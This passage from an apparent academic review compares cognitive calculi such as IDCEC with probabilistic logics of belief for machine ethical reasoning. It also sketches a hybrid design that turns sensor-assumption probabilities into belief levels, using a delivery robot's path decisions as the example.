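Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, outline a more ambitious combination of logic and probability, but have not built it. An agent would assign a probability to each relevant circumstance, and then a probability to prioritizing each moral aim in that circumstance. It would choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the circumstances and aims. Their formula requires the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one of them holds. But their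 examples include a patient being in critical condition and the patient having a history of heart disease, which can both be true.

### Are cognitive calculi more expressive?

The strongest argument for cognitive calculi is that few rivals combine quantifiers, nested mental states and proofs that a program can check. Bringsjord and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, no other logics with working automated reasoners are as expressive. They reject default logic and circumscription, two classic systems of defeasible reasoning, partly because neither has operators for believing, knowing, perceiving and communicating. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in 2017 that very little work existed on uncertainty in first-order modal logic, which combines quantifiers with such operators.

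Nested beliefs can matter to a delivery robot. A pedestrian may step onto the path because they expect the robot to stop, or because they have not noticed it. In IDCEC, B²(r, t, B³(p, t, stop)) means that robot r finds it likely that pedestrian p believes beyond reasonable doubt that the robot will stop. IDCEC is the only system in the table above that can express this without additions.

Probabilistic logics of belief can express how sure one agent is about another agent's degree of belief. In 1994, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a logic of knowledge and probability in which each agent has its own probabilities. Its formulas can express that a robot assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to a pedestrian being at least 95 percent sure that the robot will stop. The logic has a complete proof system but no quantifiers. Siniša Tomović, Zoran Ognjanović and Dragan Doder added quantifiers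 in a logic published in 2020. Their proof system is also complete, but it includes rules with infinitely many premises, which a program cannot apply directly.

Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues also offer a software alternative to IDCEC. They translate modal and deontic logics with quantifiers into higher-order logic, so that existing theorem provers can reason about knowledge and duty and check the resulting proofs. This approach does not grade beliefs by itself, but a designer could add axioms for grades of belief.

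The defense therefore only partly succeeds. Other logics can express graded beliefs about graded beliefs, and some have better-understood rules. The Rensselaer group's work is still distinctive in combining perception, graded belief, intention and obligation in a single language, with a program that searches for arguments in it. The value of this combination depends on the task. In the building scenarios, the adjudicator needs only each sensor's reports, which a probabilistic model can represent with one variable per sensor.

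### Combining probabilities with levels

A hybrid system could use probabilities where error rates can be measured and strength levels elsewhere. For example, a robot's manufacturer can measure how often its camera is wrong, but hardly anybody has data on how often a stranger who waves at a robot means "go ahead". The 2017 system already treats probabilities as optional, but its three-clause ranking can rank beliefs in a cycle.

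*Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, a paper on argumentation, draws a cleaner division between variables that have probabilities and purely logical variables that do not. An argument consists of a set of assumptions and a sentence deduced from them. The hybrid below uses the same idea with the group's existing prover.

1. The designer lists the assumptions on which the sensor reports depend and gives them measured probabilities. "The camera is working" has 0.98 and "the scanner is working" has 0.80.
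2. The prover searches for sets of assumptions that, together with the reports and the background axioms, prove that the path is clear. If both sensors report a clear path, either assumption is enough.
3. The program computes the probability that at least one of these sets is true, which is 0.996. This is the same number as the support in Dempster-Shafer theory.
4. A fixed table converts the result into a level. If level 2 requires 80 percent and level 3 requires 99 percent, the robot believes at level 3 that the path is clear.
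5. The robot combines this with beliefs for which it has no data. If it believes at level 2 that a person standing beside the path will stay there, it believes at level 2, by the weakest-link rule, that nobody will get in its way.

This design assigns probabilities to the assumptions, so the conclusion can be any formula the prover can handle. For example, the robot can compute a probability for "the pedestrian believes that I will stop" if this follows from the assumption that its signal light works. Every belief gets a single level, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle.

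Converting support to levels discards information, so it should happen as late as possible. Suppose the robot plans a route along fourteen such paths, and sensor failures on different paths are independent. If it converts the support for each path to a level first, it believes at level 3 that the whole route is clear. If it multiplies the support values first, it gets 0.996¹⁴, or about 0.945, which is only enough for level 2.

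As with IDCEC's consistency checks, a time limit can make the robot overconfident. If the sensors disagree and the prover runs out of time before it proves that they cannot both be working, the support for "clear" is 0.98 instead of 0.91.

A planner needs the opposite conversion, from a level to numbers. The 2023 program by Kolker and colleagues accepts both exact and verbal probabilities, using the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent's scale, on which "probable" means 75 percent, give or take 12. Suppose the robot's sensors disagree, and a person on the path would probably step aside. The chance of a collision is between 0.08 × 0.13 and 0.08 × 0.37, or roughly 1 to 3 percent. The robot can drive on if the designer allows a risk of 5 percent, but it has to wait if the limit is 0.5 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the decision depends on the exact probability that the person steps aside,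 which nobody has measured, so the robot should take another reading before it moves.
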